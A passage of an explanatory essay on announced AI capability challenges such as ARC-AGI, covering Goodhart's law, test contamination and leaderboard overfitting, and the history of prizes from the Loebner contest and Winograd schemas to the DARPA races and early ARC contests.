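# Announced AI capability challenges as targets for developers, from ARC-AGI to expert mathematics

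## What an announced challenge is and what passing one can show

An announced challenge is a test, prize or set of problems that someone publishes before any AI system can pass it. Two well-known examples are ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the software engineer François Chollet published in 2019, and FrontierMath, a 2024 collection of very hard mathematics problems. Most announced challenges are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule that let anyone run different systems on the same tasks and compare results. Developers use the scores to guide their work and to advertise it. Forecasters use them to estimate how soon AI might become transformative, meaning able to change society about as much as industrialisation did. When AI systems begin to pass a hard test, it looks like evidence that transformative AI is near.

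The strength of that evidence depends on how the developer passed the challenge. A developer can raise its score by building a more capable system or by targeting, which is work aimed at one particular test, whether or not that work helps with anything else. Both can produce the same score, so outsiders may not be able to tell them apart from the score alone.

### Why forecasters fix signposts in advance

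People were naming telling results in advance before the debate about AI timelines began. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. Planners identify the assumptions behind a plan and attach signposts to the shaky ones. The paper defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". Dewar's later book of the same title gives the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio, which assumes good weather. A forecast of evening rain, read that morning, is a signpost that comes early enough to move the dinner indoors.

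In AI forecasting, a signpost is a result that someone names in advance as evidence about how fast AI is progressing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND study that language models largely drafted and human staff directed and revised. It suggests two signposts. One is an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and the other is the automation of more than half of AI research. The study argues that either result should make planners revise the assumptions behind long timelines.

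The main reason to announce a challenge in advance, rather than judge each result as it arrives, is that people tend to change the standard once they know the outcome. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from the period of GPT-4, describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to demand intelligence, someone else writes a program that passes it, and everybody then agrees that the test never needed intelligence, because they can see how the program works. This happened with chess. The standard can also loosen, when a forecaster takes a striking new model as a reason to expect everything sooner. According to *We need Git for AI Timelines*, about half of an 18-month shift in the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published in early 2026 rested on his being "impressed" by a new model, with no account of what had impressed him or when.

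Written predictions make such errors visible. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in an earlier round were, in aggregate, about right on benchmarks for 2025 and too low on AI companies' revenue. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and far too pessimistic about revenue, the opposite of the error people usually expect. The participant suspected they had made the usual error in earlier years but could not check, because they had registered no clear predictions then.

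These points favor publishing the signpost, but Dewar and colleagues also required a signpost to be genuine, and they called misrepresentation "a serious concern". They expected ambiguity to be the harder problem, since a single United Nations peacekeeping mission, for example, would not prove that the UN had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. With a public AI test, misrepresentation is probably the harder problem. A score of 85 percent leaves little ambiguity, but it is hard to know what produced it. A developer gains by passing a test that investors and journalists watch, and it already has the rules and sample questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that firms have more reason to influence the design of the tests as the stakes rise. A forecaster could keep the signpost secret, but then nobody could check whether it had been changed later.

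### Four sources of a score

A score depends on the system's general ability, its preparation for that particular test, the computation it uses to answer, and the testing set-up.

General ability is what the forecaster wants to measure. *A benchmark is a sensor* treats a benchmark as an instrument with a limited range. Its model comes from an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and gives the expected score as

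score = σ(a(C − D)),

where C is the general capability of the system, D is the difficulty of the test, a sets how steeply the score climbs, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Read backwards, the formula turns a score into an estimate of capability. In the essay's example, a score of 50 percent on the hardest private tier of FrontierMath puts a system at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75. A score of 95 percent puts it at 176, give or take 4. The margin widens because the curve flattens near the top, where large differences in ability hardly move the score. The usual name for this condition is saturation. Everything apart from general ability goes into a noise term that is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. That is a poor description of targeting, which developers undertake only to raise scores.

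Preparation can account for much of a result. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. At equal training computation, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on tasks of the relevant kind, and both gaps shrank to about half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. When they gave the extra training to only some of the older models, a gap much like the original appeared between them and the rest. Such preparation does not require copying test questions, and the researchers insist that it is not malpractice.

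Many AI systems do better when they can use more computation to answer, known as test-time compute, by working longer or trying more often. For example, a developer can have a model answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. MirrorCode tests whether an AI system can rebuild an existing program without its source code. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, MirrorCode's main developer, Tom Adamczewski, reports that the best systems failed the largest tasks with budgets of up to about a billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. His best guess was that they would succeed with more tokens. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much computation was used, though a gain from extra computation may still reflect real ability.

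The set-up includes the harness, the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness alone can shift results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming on real software, by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Faults in the computing infrastructure can also affect results. When Anthropic ran a benchmark of command-line tasks on a cluster in Google's cloud, as many as 6 percent of the tasks failed because of such faults, most of them unrelated to the model. Simple question-and-answer tests are less affected by the set-up. Epoch AI found no significant differences between developers' own figures for leading models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and those from independent runs.

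### Hidden test sets, contamination and overfitting

Suppose a teacher writes 100 arithmetic problems, hands out 60 for practice and keeps the other 40 locked away as a hidden test set. A pupil who has memorised the practice answers gets all 60 right but fails most of the 40, so the hidden set reveals memorisation that the practice problems could not. Makers of AI tests also hold back questions, but many leading models run only on their developers' computers, so anyone who wants to test them must send the questions there. A test set that models receive through company interfaces is called semi-private, while a fully private set never passes through those interfaces.

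Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone intending it. If a pupil photographs the sheet in the drawer and posts it online, and a developer later trains a model on text from the web, the model may give the right answer to problem 17 without doing any arithmetic. Searching the training data for the exact wording cannot rule out contamination because, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work, such searches miss paraphrased items and datasets derived from the test. As one warning sign, Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57 percent of the time.

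Overfitting means gains on a test that do not carry over to new items or other tasks, and it can occur even when the test problems stay secret. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each with an even chance of solving any problem of this type, and learns each version's score on the 40 hidden problems. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will average about 65 percent through luck alone. The developer announces that score, but the same version would get only about 50 percent on new problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting, since every reported score gives the developer a little information about the test that influences later choices. It recommends private test sets and a regular supply of new questions.

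Keeping the questions hidden, however, does little to prevent the kind of preparation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured. A developer who knows that the hidden questions are two-digit multiplications can generate a million of them to train on.

### Goodhart's law

These troubles are examples of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a pattern in the statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later generalisation that *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits to Strathern. The problem was familiar in schools long before AI developers encountered it, and *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares it to coaching and teaching to the test.

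As a slogan, Goodhart's law is not much help because it groups together failures that need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure. Each has a goal G, here general ability, and a measure M that stands in for it, here the test score.

Regressional Goodhart does not require bad intentions. If M equals G plus random error, whoever picks the highest M picks a high error along with a high G. The version that scored 65 percent is an example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because an observer who knows the size of the error can lower the score to correct for it. But the effect depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it stays weak when errors follow a normal distribution. When very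 large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in ability, a higher score can go with lower ability among the highest scorers. A leaderboard would show this pattern if a few entrants had obtained the answers.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a score lies outside the range where anyone has observed its link to ability. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually also remember a client's case and follow a long argument. GPT-4 passed the exam too, but *Toward Better AI Milestones* points out that it lacked the memory and reliable extended reasoning that legal practice requires. The link between passing the exam and competence had been observed in human candidates, none of whom had absorbed as much exam material as GPT-4.

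In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score by a means that does not advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. Scores on two different tests may both rise, while each becomes a worse predictor of the other. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models did no better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. An advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same items in the multiple-choice style of MMLU, so the newer models were apparently better at multiple choice but not at common sense.

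Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party whose aims differ from the forecaster's. The forecaster announces a test to measure ability, and a developer who wants a good headline then acts knowing what the test is. Sarma and colleagues recall that Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public leaderboard, after tuning it for conversational style. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released. Rewards can make this problem worse. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people in India to breed them.

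*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this classification on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional variant hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force for public tests. Chance error affects every measurement, including unannounced tests, but announcing a test gives people a reason to act on the score.

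### How far a pass should move a forecast

A small calculation shows the size of the effect. The numbers are invented. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.30 to the hypothesis that AI is making rapid general progress. Suppose also that, if nobody targets a certain test, some system will pass it by a given date with probability 0.80 if progress is rapid and 0.10 if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives after a pass

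(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

If developers target the test, preparation raises the chance of a pass in both cases, but more where general ability would have fallen short, so the chances become 0.95 and 0.50. The same rule then gives 0.285 / 0.635, or about 0.45.

| | Chance of a pass if progress is rapid | Chance of a pass if it is not | Forecast after a pass | Forecast after a failure |
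|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody targets the test | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Developers target the test | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

How strongly a pass supports rapid progress depends on the ratio between the two chances of a pass. Without targeting, a pass is eight times as likely under rapid progress as without it. With targeting, it is only 1.9 times as likely, so a pass leaves the forecaster who expected to be convinced close to undecided. A failure becomes more informative, because it now means that a determined effort fell short. Targeting also roughly doubles the overall chance of a pass, from 0.31 to about 0.64, so a forecaster who ignores targeting will see apparent confirmation more often and overrate it each time.

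The conclusion that targeting weakens the evidence from a pass is fairly robust. The chance of a pass under rapid progress was already 0.80 and has little room to grow, so almost any substantial increase in the chance of a pass without rapid progress weakens the evidence. The conclusion that targeting strengthens the evidence from a failure is less robust, because it requires targeting to cut the chance of failure by a larger factor under rapid progress than without it. In the table, that chance drops from 0.20 to 0.05 under rapid progress and from 0.90 to 0.50 without it. If targeting had raised the chance of a pass under rapid progress only to 0.85, the forecaster's probability of rapid progress after a failure would be 0.11, which is higher than the 0.09 without targeting.

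The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows whether the developer targeted the test, but developers rarely publish their training data. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance of targeting, regardless of the pace of progress, should put the probability at about 0.56 after a pass. The decision to target may also be informative, if developers target tests they already expect to pass.

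### The case for aiming at a test

A more basic objection is that the example also treats the pace of general progress as settled before anyone starts work on the test, when many people set challenges to change that pace. *Toward Better AI Milestones* lists focusing collective effort as a purpose of milestones, separate from measuring progress, and Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law as a precedent. It began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the chip industry used to schedule its research, and chips did improve.

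On this view, the greater danger is a shortage of good targets. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems may still be unable to keep learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark for that ability exists. Preparing for a test can also be useful in itself, since a model trained on thousands of mathematics problems is more useful to people who need such problems solved. And if a test is varied enough, with items that are new each time and well hidden, shortcuts may stop working. The easiest way to pass is then to build the ability the test is meant to measure, and targeting the test becomes ordinary research with a clear goal. In the example, such work might raise the probability of rapid progress from 0.30 to, say, 0.45 before any result comes in. A pass would then bring the forecaster's estimate to 0.61 instead of 0.45.

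Some evidence suggests that targeting distorts scores less than critics fear. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) divided benchmarks into those on which at least one leading developer had publicly reported a score and those on which none had, then estimated each model's general capability separately from each group. If developers were optimising for the tests they advertise, or reporting selectively, models should look stronger on the reported group. The differences were not much larger than those produced by random divisions of the benchmarks. This is reassuring about the average benchmark, but the method could miss some distortion. Skill at a common format such as multiple choice would raise scores in both groups without creating a gap between them, and the effect of intense optimisation for one famous test could be too small to see in an average over many.

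The disagreement is therefore about particular tests and the easiest way to pass each one. For chess, the easiest way was a mechanical search through possible moves, with some rules of thumb for judging positions. This did not involve general reasoning.

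## Earlier prizes and hidden tests, 1990 to 2020

Public AI contests existed long before ARC-AGI, and they had two main problems. Some scores fell when the same systems were tested on new items. Other scores held up on new items, but the systems' abilities were much narrower than the organisers had hoped. A hidden test set guards against the first problem only while entrants cannot work out what it contains, and they can learn a lot about it from their scores alone.

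### How scores leak a hidden test set

Kaggle, a website founded in 2010 that hosts machine-learning contests, publishes the test questions but withholds the answers. Entrants submit their answers, and during the contest a public leaderboard shows their scores on one part of the questions. After the deadline, the site ranks entrants by their scores on the remaining, private part.

An entrant who changes one answer and sees the public score rise has learned that answer. Limits on the number of submissions make this slow, but Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a quicker attack for questions with two possible answers:

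1. Submit many lists of random answers. Each will be about half right, some slightly more and some slightly less.
2. Keep the lists that scored better than half.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept lists agree on.

Suppose the public part has 4,000 questions. A kept list will, by luck, answer about 50.6 percent of them correctly. The lists were lucky on different questions, so a vote among them combines their small advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, the vote should get about 61 percent on the public part, compared with about 52.6 percent for the luckiest single list. The vote still gets 50 percent on the private part, because the entrant knows nothing about the subject. In general, the false gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public questions.

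Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, gives entrants less information. The leaderboard changes an entrant's score only if a new submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of one percentage point and a previous best of 70, the leaderboard still shows 70 after a submission that scores 55 or 70.4, but shows 72 after one that scores 71.6. The attacker can no longer tell a slightly lucky list from a slightly unlucky one. The score can also improve only about 100 times, however many lists the attacker sends.

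Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the displayed best score then stays, with high probability, within a constant multiple of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

On a test with 4,000 questions, increasing submissions from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the false gain on an ordinary leaderboard by 10 but raises this bound by only about 13 percent. The guarantee covers only an entrant's best score so far, not the other submissions. It also weakens when one person holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that lets entrants overfit severely when the test set is small.

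Blum and Hardt also ran a version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The rankings hardly differed from Kaggle's own, since the entrants had done little overfitting.

### What happened on fresh items

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 researchers had spent almost a decade comparing image classifiers on it, often tuning them against the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images to see whether classifiers would score as well on it. They took candidate images from the same photo site and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them using instructions modelled on the original ones. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83 percent to 72.

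The ranking of the models barely moved. The model in first place fell to third and the one in fourth place rose to first, while the models in 21st and 64th place stayed where they were. A straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

A model that led another by 10 points on the old images led by about 11 on the new ones. Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did. If years of tuning had produced false gains, the later models should have lost the most, because they had the most opportunity to benefit from that tuning.

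Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. To test this, they built other versions of the set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, choosing images that more of the workers had picked as examples of their category. Average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test for the version with the most widely picked images, and about 12 points lower for the version closest to the original procedure. This is good evidence that the choice of images can explain the drop, though the researchers could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

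For forecasting, the models' ranking was therefore much more reliable than their scores. On a more lenient measure, which counts a model as correct if the right answer is among its five best guesses, scores dropped by 6 points, equal to about five years of progress. Models could have reached a milestone set at a fixed percentage years earlier or later, depending on details of image selection that nobody had thought important.

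In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the public and private parts of the test sets in 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle usually divides the questions at random, so the two parts should be equally hard. The most popular contest they examined in detail had about 35,000 submissions and showed little sign of overfitting. In other contests they found some overfitting among the highest-scoring entries, but it was typically below one percentage point. Large gaps came mostly from contests that had divided the data badly or had very few items. One had a public test set of 90 items, and another had about 4,000 items that came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. The private set of ARC-AGI-1 had 100 tasks, and entrants had received about 10,000 scores on it by 2024,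 according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

Individual entrants did sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) treats such gaps between public and final results as a warning about fixed test sets in general. However, some of its main examples are the contests with the largest gaps, so the survey by Roelofs and colleagues is a better guide to what usually happens.

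There was little overfitting, even though the attack is easy. A possible explanation from Blum and Hardt is that entrants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new version clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily. Kaggle's entrants also had little reason to cheat the public leaderboard, because the private one decided the prize. By contrast, a company that advertises its score on a well-known test may not be judged on a second score. Neither study could detect preparation for a whole type of question, since such preparation raises scores on old and new items alike.

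### Passing without the expected ability

In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner funded a yearly contest based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber served as a referee at the first contest and described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Because the organisers knew that no program could pass as human in an open conversation, they limited each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile".

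Joseph Weintraub, who wrote the winning program, chose "whimsical conversation" as its topic. The program mostly repeated the judges' words or replied with non sequiturs, but on this topic nonsense looked like whimsy. Five of the ten judges rated it human. Three judges took a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one because they thought no human would know so much. Weintraub won $1,500, and Shieber thought he deserved it for finding the loophole.

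The organisers later dropped the topic limits, but entrants could still choose a character who would excuse odd replies. The 1998 winner, described in *Human-Computer Conversation*, posed as a teenage castaway asking for help over the internet. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) reports that nobody had yet won the main prize for passing the full test. The contest ran until 2019.

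Shieber objected mainly to awarding a prize every year for a goal that was decades away. He imagines a contest for human-powered flight in 1492. Somebody wins the first round with springs on his shoes, and since a year is too short to invent the wing, everyone else builds bigger springs. After 25 years the organisers conclude that flight has made no progress. Robert Epstein, who organised the first Loebner contest, later said something similar about AI. Shieber thought he was wrong, because the useful research of the time did not show up in imitation conversations. The contest could therefore make AI look both better and worse than it was.

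The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a better test, and *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, set out the full design. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. The test uses one version of each pair, picked at random, so any rule that ignores the changed word will be right only half the time.

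Levesque and colleagues said that a program which passed the test would very probably be "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people", but they did not go so far as to say it would really be thinking. They believed a program would need commonsense knowledge of things like space, time and emotions, though they would accept a statistical method if it worked. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, who set out a plan for a contest in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2016), expected the technology behind a winning system to improve machine translation and to help with planning, diagnosis and story understanding.

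That contest took place in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that four teams entered six systems. To reach the second round, a system had to answer 90 percent of 60 pronoun questions correctly. The best system scored 58 percent, after the organisers corrected punctuation in the input file. In an earlier trial of the candidate questions, 21 people gave the intended answer 91 percent of the time.

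Language models beat the test three years later, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. In May 2019 a language model with extra training on pronoun problems reached 72.5 percent on the standard collection of 273 sentences. In June another reached 89 percent on a related test that used unpublished sentences. In November a team that had collected about 44,000 similar problems from online workers reached 90.1 percent on the standard collection.

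The result on unpublished sentences shows that the models had done more than memorise answers. But in 37 of the 273 sentences, ordinary word associations gave the answer away. For example, people speak of repairing a roof more often than repairing a tree. Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments in which scores fell considerably after researchers tightened the scoring and removed such clues.

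The five authors, three of whom had helped develop the challenge, concluded that it was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. They wrote that their mistake was to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned in an email that a prize would draw clever engineers to this one narrow task and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, had said that a smart graduate student could probably crack it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

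Hofstadter was right about what the 2019 systems had shown, and a forecaster who took the pass as proof that they had common sense would have been wrong. The pass was still a good reason to watch language models, because the systems relied on large language models trained on general text, and later versions of that technology learned to do many other things.

### Two prizes with practical goals

In 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Contestants had about 100 million past ratings to learn from. Netflix reported their scores on one hidden set of ratings and used another to choose the winner. A team called BellKor's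 Pragmatic Chaos won in 2009 with an error of 0.8567 stars, against 0.9525 for Cinematch, an improvement of 10.06 percent. Its entry blended the predictions of hundreds of models.

This score held up on hidden ratings, but Netflix did not put the full blend into service. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained on the company's blog in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. By then Netflix was also moving from posting DVDs to streaming, where it could see what people watched, and predicted star ratings mattered less. The company did use two methods from a 2007 interim winner, but the last few points towards the 10 percent target took a great deal of work that had little value outside the contest.

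The robot races run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, turned out better. In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry travelled a little over 7 miles, and nobody won the prize. In October 2005, DARPA doubled the prize for a 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Sebastian Thrun and colleagues, who built Stanley, wrote in 2006 that it relied heavily on machine learning to tell drivable ground from obstacles. Thrun started Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and recruited engineers from the races.

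Shieber had suggested in 1994 that a prize like this works when it has a clear purpose, sets a task just beyond existing technology, and is not awarded merely for being the best entrant that year. His model was the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which the industrialist Henry Kremer established in 1959 and a team led by Paul MacCready won in 1977. Shieber doubted that any test of intelligent behaviour could meet these conditions, because one easy enough to attempt would reward tricks. He pointed to contests in extracting facts from text, where entrants had increasingly turned to spotting keywords and matching templates.

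The DARPA races met his conditions. The military wanted driverless vehicles, and the failures of 2004 were close enough to success for teams to fix many of them in 18 months. The test was also a sample of the task itself. DARPA gave out the exact route only two hours before the start, and a vehicle that finished had steered itself around obstacles for 132 miles. It is hard to think of a shortcut for this comparable to those that let a program choose the right pronoun without understanding the objects in the sentence.

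Even so, the course had no pedestrians or city traffic, and Stanley's 2005 win was a poor guide to when driverless cars would reach the public. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix only in October 2020, fifteen years later.

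## ARC-AGI-1 and its contests, 2019 to 2024

One of the systems that beat the Winograd schemas in November 2019 had been trained on tens of thousands of similar problems. That month François Chollet, then at Google, published a set of puzzles meant to make such training useless. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The name ARC-AGI-1 came later. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability.

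### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program can play chess at any level and still be unable to learn draughts. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, since nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer the same about a program that relied on extensive training data or built-in knowledge to reach that level.

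He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it does not already know. The full definition draws on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In simplified form it is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much the final test differs from what the system practised on. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a new game, but one needs ten rounds and the other ten million, the faster learner is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly. Chollet offered the definition as a guide for designing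 tests and did not claim it was the only correct one.

Chollet wanted test items that were new to the developer as well as to the system, and he called success on them developer-aware generalization. His example of what can go wrong is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer, Thomas Evans, had worked out how to solve such puzzles and written the solution into the code, so in Chollet's view Evans had solved them rather than the program.

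### A task and its defences

An ARC task consists of pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The solver sees about three demonstration pairs, each with an input and an output, and then a new input. It must determine the size of the matching output grid and fill in every cell correctly. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and the later contests allowed two.

In one of his tasks, a red shape has to move towards a blue shape until they touch. A simplified version, with R for a red cell, B for a blue cell and a dot for an empty one, could have these two demonstrations:

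| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| R · · · B | · · · R B |
| B · · R · | B R · · · |

In both demonstrations, the red cell moves towards the blue cell and stops when it touches it. It moves three cells right in the first and two cells left in the second, so neither a fixed direction nor a fixed distance fits both. The test input is a taller grid with a red cell at the top of a column and a blue cell four rows below it, so the red cell moves down three rows. Neither demonstration contains a vertical move, but most people would hardly notice that they were applying the rule in a new direction.

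Chollet released 400 training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks and kept another 200 private. The contests scored entries on 100 of the private ones. He made most of the tasks by hand because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. He also tried to give each task its own rule. The tasks contain no words or cultural symbols and require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which covers objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet reported that each task had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs.

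Chollet also listed weaknesses in ARC. Its thousand tasks might overlap more than he intended, and there might be shortcuts he had not foreseen. Above all, nobody had shown that a high score predicted success at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) extends this last point into a general objection that the test may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet's supporting evidence was that people's results on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at many other tasks. That link may not hold in machines, as with GPT-4 and the bar exam. It could carry over to ARC only if developers had no way to prepare for the test.

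### Brute-force search, 2020 to 2023

Chollet held a Kaggle contest in 2020 to find out whether the test was "hackable", as he told Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024). The contest offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the foundation that now runs the tests, the winner solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by brute-force program search.

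The developer first writes a library of small operations on grids, such as "mirror the grid", "keep the largest object" or "slide an object until it touches another". For each task, a program tries every operation, then every chain of two, then every chain of three. It keeps the chains that turn all the demonstration inputs into their outputs and applies them to the test input. In the example above, the search would succeed quickly if the library contained the sliding operation and would probably fail if it did not.

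Chollet put the size of such libraries at 100 to 200 operations. With 150 operations, there are 22,500 chains of two, about 3.4 million chains of three and more than 500 million chains of four. The search therefore soon becomes too large to find rules that need many steps. Developers can prune it, but only by adding more of their own knowledge about what ARC rules tend to look like.

Researchers learned very little from the method about other tasks. Its operations are useless outside coloured grids, and any understanding in the system came from a person who had studied the public tasks. Still, it did better than GPT-3, the general-purpose alternative, which OpenAI released that year. People tried GPT-3 on the public tasks, and Chollet recalled that it scored zero.

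Progress over the next three years was slow. *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (Melanie Mitchell, 2024) reports that the top two entries of 2020 together solved 31 percent of the tasks. Lab42, a Swiss AI laboratory, ran two more contests, the 2022 and 2023 ARCathons, each with $100,000 in prizes. By early 2024 the record on the private tasks was only 34 percent.

### A million-dollar contest

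In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. Most of the money was for the first team to reach 85 percent. Entries had to run without internet access on limited hardware and finish 100 tasks in 12 hours. These limits excluded the leading commercial models. Winners also had to publish their methods.

Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85 percent, but that figure came from online workers who had attempted the easier training tasks. On the harder public evaluation tasks, people apparently averaged closer to 60 percent, well below the target.

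The contest drew 1,430 teams, and the ARChitects won with 53.5 percent on the private tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists a higher score, 55.5 percent, for MindsAI, which could not win because it did not publish its system. Nobody claimed the grand prize.

### Sampling thousands of programs

Within days of the launch, an AI safety researcher had shown what a commercial model could do without the contest's limits. Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, replaced the hand-written library with a language model that writes ordinary Python code. For each task, his method ran as follows:

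1. Give GPT-4o the grids as images and as text. The text lists the cells of each shape and the cells that change between input and output.
2. Add several handwritten examples of careful reasoning, then have the model reason about the rule and write a program for it. Repeat this about 5,000 times.
3. Run every program on the demonstrations. Pick the 12 most promising failures, show the model what each one got wrong, and collect about 3,000 attempted repairs.
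4. Take the programs that reproduce all the demonstrations, let them vote on the test output, and submit the three most common answers.

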